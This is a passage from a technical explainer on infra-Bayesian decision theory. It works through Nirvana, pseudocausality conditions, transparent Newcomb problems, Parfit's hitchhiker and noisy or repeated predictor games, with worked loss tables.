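The two halves differ only in the loss for taking one box and finding it empty, which is 1 if this can happen and 0 if it is a contradiction. That difference alone turns a two-boxer into a one-boxer. The other outcome in which the predictor is wrong, taking both boxes and finding $1,001,000, has a loss of 0 in both halves, and Murphy would never have picked it.

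### The objection that the answer is built in

Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, and named Newcomb's problem as an example. One critic replied that the modeller puts the solution in by hand, by deciding that certain combinations of policy and prediction are impossible, giving them infinite reward (Nirvana), and relying on the worst-case rule to ignore them. The critic asked why the modeller doesn't simply delete those combinations, and argued that using Nirvana makes the agent seem to have reasoned its way to one-boxing when the modeller has in effect removed the alternative. The critic would have been more impressed if the infinite reward had followed from the theory without anyone adding it.

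The objection has some force, since a single changed entry in the loss table accounts for the whole difference in behaviour. Replacing Nirvana with a contradiction does not answer it, because the modeller still has to write the rule that makes the transition vanish when the agent acts against the policy in the state. Kosoy notes that this version needs no imaginary state, because the transition vanishes instead.

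One reply is that the theory does allow us to cross the cases out. A belief function can list, for each policy, only the outcomes that contain no Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem, that leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The worst-case values stay the same, because Murphy never picked the removed outcomes. A translation theorem from 2020 shows that we can remove Nirvana from a hypothesis in this way, and under a further condition put it back, without changing any policy's value. Nirvana is therefore optional, but keeping it gives us a set of ordinary environments that an agent can interact with step by step.

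Kosoy and Appel also proved a result for belief functions that never contained Nirvana. Any policy-dependent environment defines such a belief function, which assigns to each policy the distribution over histories that results when the predictor foresees that policy. The best policies under this belief function are exactly those that updateless decision theory would choose. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for instance, it covers an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next hundred rounds. It does not cover an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because a single change of plan in the remote future would then empty the box today.

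These results explain why we should not just cross the cases out, but they also support much of the critic's point. If the belief function lists a million for one policy and a thousand for the other, choosing the first takes no special theory. Appel conceded something similar in 2020 when he described the analysis of decision problems as cheating in a sense, because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. He thought it more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the hypothesis by facing the problem repeatedly. Kosoy also appeals to learning in her direct reply to the critic, arguing that Newcomb-like problems matter because classical reinforcement learners can fail in repeated versions of them. If she is right, the theory's main contribution is to learning, and a calculation that begins with the correct hypothesis cannot show it.

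### Deriving Nirvana by conditioning

Appel's 2021 work responds more directly to the complaint that Nirvana was added by hand rather than derived. It starts by distinguishing third-person from first-person hypotheses. A third-person hypothesis describes how the whole world might go, including what the agent does. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and describes what would follow. To compare policies, an agent with a third-person hypothesis needs a way to turn it into a first-person one. The obvious way is to condition on the statement "this policy was played", once for each policy.

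In infra-Bayesianism, conditioning requires choosing what reward to assign to the cases it excludes. When the agent updates on an observation, it credits each a-measure with the reward it would have earned on the branches that did not occur, because its policy covers those branches too and it still cares about them. But when the agent considers what would happen if it one-boxed, it has no reason to care about what it would earn by two-boxing. This leaves open what reward it should assign to the cases in which it plays a different policy.

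Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a belief set has two members. One gives the agent a 0.2 probability of one-boxing, and the other gives it 0.8. If the excluded cases count as 0, conditioning on one-boxing gives these values:

- member with probability 0.2: 0.2 × (expected reward if the agent one-boxes)
- member with probability 0.8: 0.8 × (expected reward if the agent one-boxes)

The 0.2 member will usually have the lower value, so the agent would judge one-boxing mainly by the member that considers it unlikely. If the excluded cases count as 1, the values become:

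- member with probability 0.2: 0.2 × (expected reward if the agent one-boxes) + 0.8
- member with probability 0.8: 0.8 × (expected reward if the agent one-boxes) + 0.2

Now the 0.8 member usually has the lower value, which is more sensible, so Appel gives the excluded cases the maximum reward. This is the Nirvana rule, but here it comes from a general method of conditioning, without reference to predictors.

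Appel also explains why a contradiction should have the maximum reward. Combining two claims about the world means keeping only the members their sets share. If the claims contradict each other, no members are left for Murphy to pick. Removing members from a set never lowers its worst-case value, so the empty set must have a value at least as high as any other. That value is infinity if rewards are unbounded, and 1 if they lie between 0 and 1. Appel proved that conditioning with the maximum reward is the same as leaving every consistent outcome unchanged and replacing every inconsistent one with a contradiction.

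To apply this to Newcomb's problem, we divide all the payoffs by $1,001,000, so that $1,000,000 becomes about 0.999 and $1,000 about 0.001. The third-person belief set contains a world in which the agent one-boxes and the opaque box is full, and a world in which it two-boxes and the opaque box is empty. The agent maximises worst-case reward.

| | World where the agent one-boxes, box full | World where the agent two-boxes, box empty | Worst case |
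|--|--|--|--|
| Condition on one-boxing | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Condition on two-boxing | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

This matches the earlier Nirvana calculation, except that a reward of 1 replaces infinity. There is no need to add Nirvana, because conditioning produces both entries of 1.

The modeller still made two choices about the belief set that affect the answer. One was to leave out any world in which the agent one-boxes and finds the box empty. If we add that world, the worst case conditional on one-boxing is 0, so the agent two-boxes. Omega's accuracy is therefore still an assumption, but it is now a belief about the world instead of a rule about rewards.

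The other choice was to include a separate world for each policy. Suppose the agent is certain that it will one-box, so its set contains only the world where it one-boxes and the box is full. Conditioning on one-boxing gives 0.999. Conditioning on two-boxing gives 1, because the set contains no world where the agent two-boxes. The agent's certainty that it will one-box therefore leads it to two-box. Similarly, in modal decision theory, where an agent searches for proofs about its own behaviour, proving that it will not take an action leads the agent to take it.

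Appel concludes that the agent's belief set should leave its own choice completely open, with at least one member for each option. He justifies this by comparing the agent to an adversary of its own beliefs. The agent can see any prediction of its action and then do something else, so its beliefs should not include one.

The cosmic ray problem shows how much depends on this. An agent gets a reward of 0.4 for going left and 0.5 for going right, but there is a small chance that cosmic rays will reverse its choice and damage its later decisions, leaving it with a reward of 0. The problem is meant to expose a flaw in evidential decision theory. An agent that is nearly certain it will go left may treat going right as evidence that rays have struck, and so go left. Appel works through three ways of writing the agent's beliefs.

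| Belief set | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|--|--|--|--|
| One distribution: 0.999 left without rays, 0.001 right because of rays | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two distributions: certainly left without rays; certainly right because of rays | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: 0.999 left without rays and 0.001 right because of rays; 0.999 right without rays and 0.001 left because of rays | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

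With the single distribution, the agent goes right only because it believed it would not. It would still assign going right a value of 0.999 if the right path were worthless. The second belief set describes a world in which going right causes the rays, so going left is correct. Only the third fits the original story, in which the agent can intend either direction and rays rarely interfere. Under this set, the values of going right and left are within 0.001 of their ordinary rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and the agent goes right because that path has the higher reward.

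Appel's derivation is a good answer to the charge that Nirvana is arbitrary, because maximum reward for a contradiction follows from how the theory combines and conditions beliefs. The rule also applies to cosmic rays, just as it does to predictors. The derivation is less convincing against the objection that the theory adds nothing to our understanding of Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes because it believes that Omega's prediction matches its choice, and evidential decision theory gets the same result from the same belief with a much simpler formalism.

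Crossing out cases by hand is also not always equivalent to using Nirvana. By hand, we could cross out every case in which the predictor foresees a policy other than the agent's own. Nirvana excludes only those cases in which the agent might actually act in a way the predictor did not foresee. The two methods exclude the same cases in the opaque-box problem, because the agent always gets to act, but they differ in Parfit's hitchhiker. If the driver foresees a refusal and leaves, an agent that would have paid never gets the chance to pay. It has not acted against the policy the driver foresaw, so it does not reach Nirvana, and Murphy can leave it in the desert.

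## The pseudocausality condition

In Parfit's hitchhiker, we can use a belief function that lists only the true outcome of each policy, so a payer gets the ride and pays, and a refuser is left in the desert. This prevents Murphy from stranding a willing payer, but converting the belief function into a set of environments makes that outcome possible again. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 pseudocausality condition identifies the belief functions that this conversion preserves.

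### The 2020 condition

A policy could produce a history if every action in the history is the one the policy would take at that point. The observations can be anything. Write Θ(π) for the set of a-measures that a belief function Θ gives to policy π, and suppose that none of them contains Nirvana. The belief function is pseudocausal if the following holds for every pair of policies π and π′:

if (m, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ could produce every history to which m gives probability, then (m, b) is in Θ(π′).

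The pseudocausality condition requires that if a measure is allowed for one policy, it is also allowed for every policy that acts the same way in all situations to which the measure assigns positive probability. The agent's hypothetical actions in situations with zero probability under the measure therefore cannot rule it out.

The list of true outcomes for the hitchhiker violates this condition. Under the refusing policy, the only possible history is that the driver leaves. That history is also consistent with the paying policy, because the agent never gets to decide about payment in it. The condition therefore requires the list to allow "the driver leaves" under the paying policy, but the list omits it. If we add it, paying and refusing have the same worst case, and the agent no longer has a reason to pay.

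The condition comes from asking which belief functions a set of environments could generate. Suppose the refusing policy runs in an environment where the driver leaves and Nirvana does not occur. The paying policy would produce the same history there, again without Nirvana, because an environment responds only to the history and the latest action, and the two policies differ only in a situation that this environment never reaches. So if a belief function is generated by running every policy through a set of environments that includes this one and recording the Nirvana-free results, it must contain this history under both policies.

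We can also read the condition as a constraint on predictors. Suppose a predictor mistakes an agent with policy π′ for one with policy π. The agent can expose the mistake only by reaching a situation where the two policies differ. If it has any chance of getting there, it has a chance of Nirvana, so Murphy avoids the mistake. If it has no chance, nothing will contradict the prediction, and a pseudocausal belief function must allow for the mistake. Appel calls this roughly a fairness condition, under which what happens to the agent cannot depend on what its policy does in situations of probability zero.

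An arbitrarily small chance of Nirvana is enough to stop Murphy gaining from a misprediction only if Nirvana is worth infinite reward. In 2021 Appel restated the condition for rewards between 0 and 1, with a contradiction worth 1. This version is stricter. For every measure allowed for π and every reward function, the expected reward must be at least the worst-case value of π′ when the reward is changed to 1 on every history that π′ could not produce. Murphy then never gains from a misprediction.

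In Appel's example of a problem that fails this test, an agent has died and faces the Egyptian god Anubis. Anubis either admits the agent to the afterlife or has it devoured, depending on what he predicts it would do in some rare situation in the afterlife. If an agent he misjudges still has a 1% chance of reaching that situation and proving him wrong, that chance adds at most 0.01 to its expected reward, which hardly makes up for a much higher risk of being devoured. Murphy would therefore have Anubis misjudge the agent, though he would not if the reward in Nirvana were infinite.

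### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Pseudocausal hypotheses are one of three classes of hypotheses in the 2020 theory. All three share some technical requirements, such as that their sets be closed and convex and that changes to a policy in the distant future have only a limited effect on the present.

A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments and may contain Nirvana. Every a-measure it allows for one policy must come from some environment (possibly scaled, and with a constant added) whose results for all the other policies are also allowed for those policies. A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and meets the pseudocausality condition. An acausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and has no further restriction. Every pseudocausal hypothesis is therefore also acausal, but a problem "needs" the acausal class only if the pseudocausal class cannot represent it.

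These definitions are hard to picture, and Appel later called the post that introduced them somewhat embarrassing because it had so many technical conditions. In 2021 he described each class by what a state of the world has to contain. He looked for a kind of state rich enough to represent every belief function in the class, but not so rich that it also represents others.

| Class | What a state contains | How the agent's choice matters |
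|--|--|--|
| Causal | A deterministic environment | The environment responds to each action |
| Pseudocausal | A complete history of actions and observations | An action that departs from the history is a contradiction |
| Acausal | A policy and a history it could produce | The choice of policy rules out every state that contains a different policy |

Appel calls the history in a pseudocausal state a destiny, which Murphy picks in advance. The agent sees the destiny's observations as long as it takes the destiny's actions. If it does anything else, the result is a contradiction, which has the maximum reward. To avoid a bad destiny, the agent must therefore take an action that contradicts it, and it can do this only at a point the destiny reaches. The state contains no record of what the agent would do anywhere else.

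An acausal state does contain that record. The agent's policy counts as a fact that was true from the beginning, so conditioning on it removes every state in which a predictor foresaw a different policy, even if the agent would never have had a chance to prove the predictor wrong. In the hitchhiker problem, it removes the state in which the driver predicts a refusal and abandons an agent whose policy is to pay.

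Appel proved a theorem that explains why the step-by-step constructions cannot match this. It covers any mathematically well-behaved process with hidden states in which Murphy picks each transition from a set. When a policy interacts with such a process one action at a time, the resulting belief function is pseudocausal, apart from normalisation, whatever the hidden states contain. Gelb's supra-POMDP is a process of this kind. Its states include a policy, but Murphy picks that policy freely at the start, and only the agent's later actions can contradict it. The construction therefore produces a pseudocausal belief function from every Newcombian problem. If the true outcomes don't form one, the construction must add something to them.

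The pseudocausality condition allows the predictor in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, although the name "pseudocausal" might suggest that predictors are excluded. A one-boxing policy could not produce the history "take both boxes, receive $1,000", and a two-boxing policy could not produce "take one box, receive $1,000,000", so the condition requires nothing to be added. One reader's summary of the 2021 work mistakenly said that Newcomb's problem requires a policy in the state, and that the pseudocausal class rules out any influence from the policy. Appel replied that a kind of non-causal influence remains, because an agent can still act to make bad outcomes inconsistent, and that only the transparent version of Newcomb's problem needs the acausal class.

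### Adding and removing Nirvana

The 2020 translation theorem requires a further condition, pseudocausality, for adding Nirvana back to a hypothesis. Removing every a-measure that contains Nirvana from a causal hypothesis gives a pseudocausal one. Adding Nirvana to any pseudocausal hypothesis gives a causal one, and removing it again recovers the original hypothesis exactly.

In outline, the method for adding Nirvana is as follows.

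1. Take a measure that the hypothesis allows for some policy π.
2. Have another policy π′ play against it. As long as π′ acts as π would, events follow the measure.
3. The first time π′ acts differently, end the history in Nirvana.
4. Add the result to the set for π′. Repeat this for every measure and every policy, and complete each set with mixtures and limits.

If π′ has some chance of acting differently from π, the result contains Nirvana, and removing Nirvana discards it. If π′ has no chance of acting differently, the result is the original measure, which contains no Nirvana. Removing Nirvana then leaves that measure in place, so the hypothesis is unchanged only if the measure was already allowed for π′, which the pseudocausality condition guarantees.

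The hitchhiker problem shows what happens without the guarantee. The list of true outcomes includes the history in which the driver leaves. In that history, the payer never acts differently from the refuser, so step 4 adds "the driver leaves" to the payer's set. That outcome remains after Nirvana is removed, so the round trip has changed the problem into one in which Murphy can strand a payer.

When Nirvana is infinite, removing it from a causal hypothesis and then adding it back may not restore exactly the same sets. This discrepancy does not affect the agent, because the Nirvana-free members stay the same. Appel expected it to disappear when Nirvana has a finite maximum reward.

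A reader asked whether this means that Parfit's hitchhiker is unsalvageable when the driver is a perfect predictor. Appel answered that it is a perfectly fine acausal problem and that the theory can represent it, though not as a causal problem or a process with hidden states. An agent that receives the list of true outcomes as its belief function will pay the driver, but it cannot get the same answer from a set of ordinary environments. This failure is narrow, but it affects the part of the theory that was meant to let an agent that acts one step at a time handle policy-dependent problems.

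### Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor

The same failure occurs in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees into both boxes before choosing. Omega, a perfect predictor, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if the agent would one-box after seeing it full. A policy specifies one choice for when the second box is full and one for when it is empty, so there are four policies. The losses below use the same scale as before, from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for $0.

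| Agent's policy | What the agent sees | What it receives | Loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| Always one-box | Full box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Full box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | Empty box | $0 | 1 |
| Always two-box | Empty box | $1,000 | 0.999 |

The two policies that one-box on a full box are equally good, since an agent that follows either one never sees an empty box. An agent using updateless decision theory would choose one of them.

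In the supra-POMDP, Murphy picks the policy that Omega predicted. The agent minimises its worst-case loss. Each 0 in the next table marks a contradiction.

| Agent's policy | Omega foresaw: always one-box | Omega foresaw: one-box on full, two-box on empty | Omega foresaw: two-box on full, one-box on empty | Omega foresaw: always two-box | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Always one-box | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
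| One-box on full, two-box on empty | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always two-box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

"One-box on full, two-box on empty" now ties with "always two-box", at a loss of 0.999. Suppose the agent follows the first policy. Murphy picks a state in which Omega foresaw an agent that always two-boxes, so the second box is empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as Omega foresaw. It would have acted differently if the box had been full, but the box is never full in this state, so there is no contradiction and the agent gets $1,000.

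"Always one-box" does even worse, although it is one of the two best policies. Murphy picks a state in which Omega foresaw "two-box on full, one-box on empty". The box is again empty, and the agent one-boxes as foreseen and receives nothing. Every policy's worst case involves an empty box. Gelb notes that an agent could therefore have low regret under this supra-POMDP whether it one-boxes or two-boxes on a full box.

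An agent facing this tie could still happen to choose the right policy, but the obvious way of breaking the tie selects the wrong one. That way is to compare the tied policies column by column. "Always two-box" never has the higher loss, and it has the lower loss in the two columns where Omega predicted one-boxing on a full box, because there it reaches a contradiction while the other policy receives only $1,000,000. An agent that broke ties this way would always two-box, and against the real Omega it would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

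The belief function that lists only the true outcomes has the same fault under the 2020 condition. It lists the history "see an empty box, take both, receive $1,000" under "always two-box" but not under "one-box on full, two-box on empty", which could also produce it. Similarly, it lists "see an empty box, take only that box, receive nothing" only under "two-box on full, one-box on empty", although "always one-box" could also produce that history. Adding the two missing histories gives the worst cases in the table above.

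The critic who complained that the modeller puts the answer to Newcomb's problem in by hand took this failure as further evidence. The critic argued that it isn't an edge case, because the agent simply one-boxes when it sees proof that it one-boxes and two-boxes when it sees proof that it two-boxes. This accurately describes the policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty", but not how the agent behaves when Omega's rule depends on the empty box instead.

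### Gelb's definition and the empty-box variant

In this variant, Omega leaves the second box empty only if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. Otherwise the box contains $1,000,000. The best policy is to two-box if the box is full and one-box if it is empty. An agent with this policy always finds the box full, takes both boxes, and receives $1,001,000.

The last column of the table lists the other policies that could produce the same history.

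| Policy | Its history | Payout | Other policies that could produce it |
|--|--|--|--|
| Always one-box | Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 | One-box on full, two-box on empty |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Empty box, takes both | $1,000 | Always two-box |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 | Always two-box |
| Always two-box | Empty box, takes both | $1,000 | One-box on full, two-box on empty |

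We can check the 2020 condition one row at a time, again using the belief function that lists only the true outcomes.

- **Always one-box.** "One-box on full, two-box on empty" could produce this policy's history, but its own set contains only the empty box. The condition fails.
- **One-box on full, two-box on empty.** "Always two-box" could produce this history and already lists it, so there is no problem.
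- **Two-box on full, one-box on empty.** "Always two-box" could produce this history but does not list it. The condition fails again.
- **Always two-box.** "One-box on full, two-box on empty" could produce this history and already lists it.

So the belief function is not pseudocausal in the 2020 sense, but the supra-POMDP still gives the right answer. If we add the two missing histories, "one-box on full, two-box on empty" may receive either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and "always two-box" may receive either $1,000 or $1,001,000. The added histories pay more, so Murphy never picks them. The worst-case values remain $1,000,000 for "always one-box", $1,001,000 for "two-box on full, one-box on empty", and $1,000 for the other two policies. These are the true payouts, so the agent chooses the best policy.

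Gelb's 2025 definition takes account of this by referring to optimal policies. A Newcombian problem is pseudocausal in her sense if it has an optimal policy π* with the following property:

for every policy π, if π* could produce every history that has positive probability when the predictor foresees π, then π is also optimal.

The definition rules out any policy that is worse than π* but whose outcomes an agent following π* could still get. If such a policy existed, Murphy could have the predictor foresee it, and the agent would never contradict the prediction. If every policy that Murphy can impose in this way is optimal, the agent loses nothing.

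The empty-box variant satisfies the condition. Its only optimal policy is "two-box on full, one-box on empty", which does not appear in the last column of the table. This policy could not produce the history of "always one-box", because it takes both boxes when the second is full. It also could not produce the history shared by the two remaining policies, because it takes only one box when the second is empty. Its own history is optimal by assumption. Any misprediction that makes the agent worse off therefore leads to a contradiction.

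When Omega's rule depends on what the agent does on seeing a full box, both optimal policies fail Gelb's test. "Always one-box" could produce the history of "two-box on full, one-box on empty", which pays nothing. "One-box on full, two-box on empty" could produce the history of "always two-box", which pays $1,000. Neither of these other policies is optimal, so the problem is not pseudocausal by either definition.

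The empty-box variant also provides an answer to the critic's description of the agent. Omega leaves the box empty only for agents that would two-box on seeing it empty, so an empty box would prove that the agent two-boxes. The agent's policy is still to one-box there, giving up $1,000 in a situation that this policy prevents. The example also shows that a belief function can be pseudocausal without being causal. After we add the missing histories, no Nirvana-free environment can account for the empty box. An environment that shows it to an agent that always two-boxes must also show it to one that always one-boxes, which the belief function does not allow. An environment can account for the empty box if one-boxing on it leads to Nirvana.

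### How the two definitions differ

The 2020 condition depends only on a belief function, whereas Gelb's depends on a problem and its losses. If the belief function that lists only the true outcomes meets the 2020 condition, the problem also meets Gelb's, whatever the losses are. To see why, suppose an optimal policy could produce every history that another policy leads to. By the 2020 condition, the optimal policy must allow the other policy's distribution over histories. It allows only one distribution, so the two policies have the same distribution and equal losses, and the other policy is also optimal. The empty-box variant shows that the converse is false.

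Gelb's version seems the better test of whether the construction will recommend a good policy, and she uses it in a theorem about when the supra-POMDP's optimal loss converges to the true one. The 2020 condition is more useful for deciding whether a belief function can be converted to a set of environments and back without changing. This matters if an agent may have to use the same hypothesis with different reward functions.

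A change to the empty-box variant shows that Gelb's test depends on rewards. Omega follows the same rule but replaces the $1,000,000 with a bill for $1,000,000, which the agent has to pay whichever option it takes. The best policies are now the two that two-box on an empty box, since they avoid the bill and receive $1,000. Neither passes Gelb's test, because each could produce a history in which the agent finds the bill and loses money. Under "always two-box", the agent takes both boxes, for a net loss of $999,000. Under "one-box on full, two-box on empty", it takes only the box with the bill, for a loss of $1,000,000. Omega's rule and the possible sequences of sights and actions are the same for the prize and the bill, so the results of the 2020 condition don't change, but those of Gelb's test do.

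Murphy can exploit this by having Omega predict "two-box on full, one-box on empty" for an agent that always two-boxes. The agent finds the bill and takes both boxes, as predicted, so what it would have done with an empty box is never tested. Its worst case is a loss of $999,000, the same as for an agent that really has the predicted policy. The theory cannot distinguish between the two agents, although their true outcomes differ by $1,000,000.

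Appel's 2020 rule of thumb is that perfect predictors cause trouble only if the agent has to make a good situation worse in order to make it possible, as when it leaves the extra $1,000 next to a full box or pays the driver after reaching the city. They do no harm if the agent has to make a bad situation worse in order to prevent it, as when it one-boxes on an empty box. The rule fits those cases well, but "only" is too strong. In the bill example, an agent that always two-boxes gives up nothing in either situation, yet Murphy can still have it mistaken for an agent that deserves the bill. The trouble arises when a false prediction can put the agent somewhere worse and keep it away from every situation in which it would act differently. If Omega has even a small chance of filling or emptying the box wrongly, it may no longer be able to keep the agent away from those situations.

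## Noisy predictors, repeated play and repairs for the failing case

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect Omega that wrongly foresees two-boxing leaves the second box empty every time, so an agent that would one-box on seeing it full can never prove Omega wrong. Gelb also analyses a noisy version, in which Omega still always fills the second box for such an agent but fills it by mistake with a small probability e for any other agent.

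### Errors that expose a misprediction

Let e be 0.01, and suppose Omega predicts "always two-box" when the agent's policy is "one-box on full, two-box on empty". Omega leaves the box empty 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The other 1% of the time, the box is full and the agent takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction.

That 1% is enough to make the problem pseudocausal under both definitions. "Always two-box" now has two possible histories, "full box, takes both" and "empty box, takes both". The 2020 condition requires another policy to share this distribution only if that policy could produce both histories. An agent that one-boxes on a full box could not produce the first, so we no longer have to add the empty box to its list of outcomes. The same reasoning applies to the policy "two-box on full, one-box on empty". The problem also passes Gelb's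 test, because each of the two inferior policies now sometimes takes both boxes when the second is full, which an optimal policy never does.

An imperfect Omega makes the transparent problem pseudocausal only if it sometimes fills the box for an agent that would two-box on seeing it full. Suppose Omega never makes that mistake, but sometimes leaves the box empty for an agent that would one-box on a full box. A wrong forecast of "always two-box" then still guarantees an empty box, so the agent never gets a chance to contradict it, and the problem is still not pseudocausal. Similarly, Parfit's hitchhiker needs a driver who occasionally gives a ride to someone he expects to refuse payment, rather than one who occasionally abandons someone he expects to pay. In the version of the transparent problem where the second box may contain a bill, Omega must sometimes leave out the bill by mistake. Appel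 wrote in 2020 that the transparent problem is pseudocausal if Omega has a small chance of making a mistake. This is true if Omega can err in both directions, but not of every imperfect predictor.

Perfect prediction is an idealisation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, for example, describes the predictor in Newcomb's problem as highly accurate but not necessarily perfect.

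### What a contradiction has to be worth

Whether a 1% chance of exposing Omega changes the agent's choice in a single round depends on the value of Nirvana. The next table gives payouts for e = 0.01, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected reward. In the last column, Nirvana is worth $1,001,000, the same as the best real outcome. (The figures are arithmetic from the rules of the noisy problem.)

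| Agent's policy | True expected payout | Worst case, infinite Nirvana | Worst case, Nirvana worth $1,001,000 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,010 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | $10,010 | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With infinite Nirvana, every policy's worst case equals its true payout, because Murphy cannot afford even a 1% chance of infinite reward.

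With finite Nirvana, Murphy gains by having Omega mispredict. If the agent's policy is "one-box on full, two-box on empty", Murphy has Omega predict "always two-box". The agent then gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and Nirvana with probability 0.01, for an expected $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. An agent that always two-boxes has the same expected payoff, because it collects $1,001,000 when the box is full, which happens with probability 0.01.

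Gelb's supra-POMDP gives the same result, because it assigns zero loss to both a contradiction and $1,001,000. On her scale, where the agent minimises its worst-case loss, both policies have a loss of 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989.

Valuing Nirvana at slightly more than $1,001,000 would break the tie in favour of "one-box on full, two-box on empty". But that policy's worst-case value would still be far below its true payout of $1,000,000. For the two to match, Nirvana would have to be worth about $100 million, because a 1% chance of Nirvana has to make up for nearly all of the lost million.

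Appel's 2021 work generalises this calculation. Let a contradiction be worth 1, and pick a number x between 0 and 1. His condition says that for every possible misprediction,

chance of exposing the misprediction ≥ x × (how much the misprediction changes what happens).

He measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the condition holds and all real rewards lie between 0 and x, then letting the predictor make mistakes doesn't change the worst-case value of any policy. (This form of the condition applies to belief functions whose sets contain only probability distributions.)

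In the noisy transparent problem, a correctly predicted one-boxer always finds a full box and takes it. Under the harmful misprediction, this never happens without a contradiction, so the distance is 1. The chance of exposure is e, so x can be at most e, and real rewards can be at most e times the value of Nirvana, the reward for a contradiction. With a perfect predictor, e is zero, so no finite value of Nirvana is large enough.

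Under the condition, there are two ways to resolve Appel's Anubis problem. One is to change the problem so that the god's forecast of what the agent would do in the rare situation only slightly affects his verdict. The other is to change the agent so that it values ordinary outcomes much less than contradictions.

Changing the agent also makes it more inclined to defy predictions of its own behaviour. When an agent conditions a belief on its own action, it assigns the value of a contradiction to the cases that the action excludes. Suppose 1% of the agent's prior is on a hypothesis under which the agent has zero probability of pressing some useless button, and real rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a contradiction is worth 1, this hypothesis adds 0.01 to the value of pressing the button. If a contradiction is worth 100, the hypothesis adds 1, as much as the best real outcome, and the agent may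 press the button just to contradict it. Appel describes this as a trade-off, because raising the value of contradictions also lets the theory represent more decision problems. With infinite Nirvana, any chance of contradiction under a hypothesis with positive weight outweighs everything else.

Diffractor and Vanessa considered two versions of Nirvana in 2020. One gives infinite reward, and the other gives a reward of 1 in every later round. They preferred infinite reward because it captures more decision problems, although the other version is more elegant and closer to learning theory.

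Nirvana's infinite reward complicates the 2020 theory in several ways. A negative measure on an infinite reward would be worth minus infinity, so the theory has to exclude such measures. Averaging several causal hypotheses into a prior can break one of the conditions that define them, and avoiding this requires removing Nirvana before averaging and adding it back afterward. Updating can also fail, because an infinite reward on a branch that did not occur would make an a-measure's constant infinite, so the update has to discard such a-measures first.

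Infinite Nirvana also requires deterministic policies. An agent that randomises over its actions has some chance of contradicting any deterministic forecast. Every environment built from such a forecast would then offer it infinite expected reward, so Murphy could not choose one where the expected reward is finite.

### Repeated rounds

If Nirvana is finite, repeated play can deter Murphy from risking a contradiction even when a single round cannot. In Gelb's supra-POMDP, a contradiction removes the mass of the entire history, which cancels the loss from every round, including those already played. Murphy therefore risks more as the game gets longer.

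Gelb works out the two-round case, measuring loss as the average per round. If Omega predicts "always two-box" in both rounds, an agent that plays "one-box on full, two-box on empty" avoids contradicting the prediction only if the box is empty both times, which has probability 0.99². The agent's loss is therefore 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.979. An agent that always two-boxes never contradicts the prediction, and its loss stays at 0.989, so two rounds are enough to break the tie between the two policies.

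Over n rounds, mispredicting every time would leave Murphy with a loss of only 0.999 × 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero. He does better by mispredicting in some rounds and letting Omega foresee the true policy in the others, where the agent receives $1,000,000 at a loss of 0.001. If he mispredicts in k rounds, the mean loss is

(1 − e)ᵏ × (0.001 + 0.998 × k/n).

The first factor is the mass that remains, and the second is the mean loss on the one history that avoids a contradiction.

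Gelb uses the extreme cases to show that the loss converges to 0.001. Finding Murphy's best k takes a little more arithmetic. Ignore the 0.001 for now. Increasing k by one multiplies the loss by (1 − e) × (k + 1)/k, which is above 1 as long as k is below (1 − e)/e. So the worst k is close to 1/e, or about 100 when e is 0.01. At that point the remaining mass is about 1/2.718, and the worst-case mean loss is roughly

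1/(2.718 × e × n).

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.037. The exact calculation also gives 0.037, including the 0.001 the agent would lose even with correct predictions. The following table shows values calculated from the exact formula with e = 0.01, for an agent that minimises its worst-case mean loss.

| Rounds | Rounds Murphy mispredicts against the first policy | Loss of "one-box on full, two-box on empty" | Loss of "always two-box" |
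|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Murphy can still spoil about a tenth of 1,000 rounds, but only by giving up almost two-thirds of the mass. "Always two-box" does not improve, because it does badly even when the predictor is right.

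In the last row, Murphy makes no mispredictions. Even correctly predicted rounds each add 0.001 to the agent's loss, and every misprediction risks 1% of the accumulated total. After 98,901 rounds, that risk outweighs the most that one misprediction can add, so the worst case is exactly the true loss. If we set the loss for $1,000,000 to zero, correctly predicted rounds add no loss for Murphy to risk. He then mispredicts about 99 rounds however long the game lasts, and the loss continues to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

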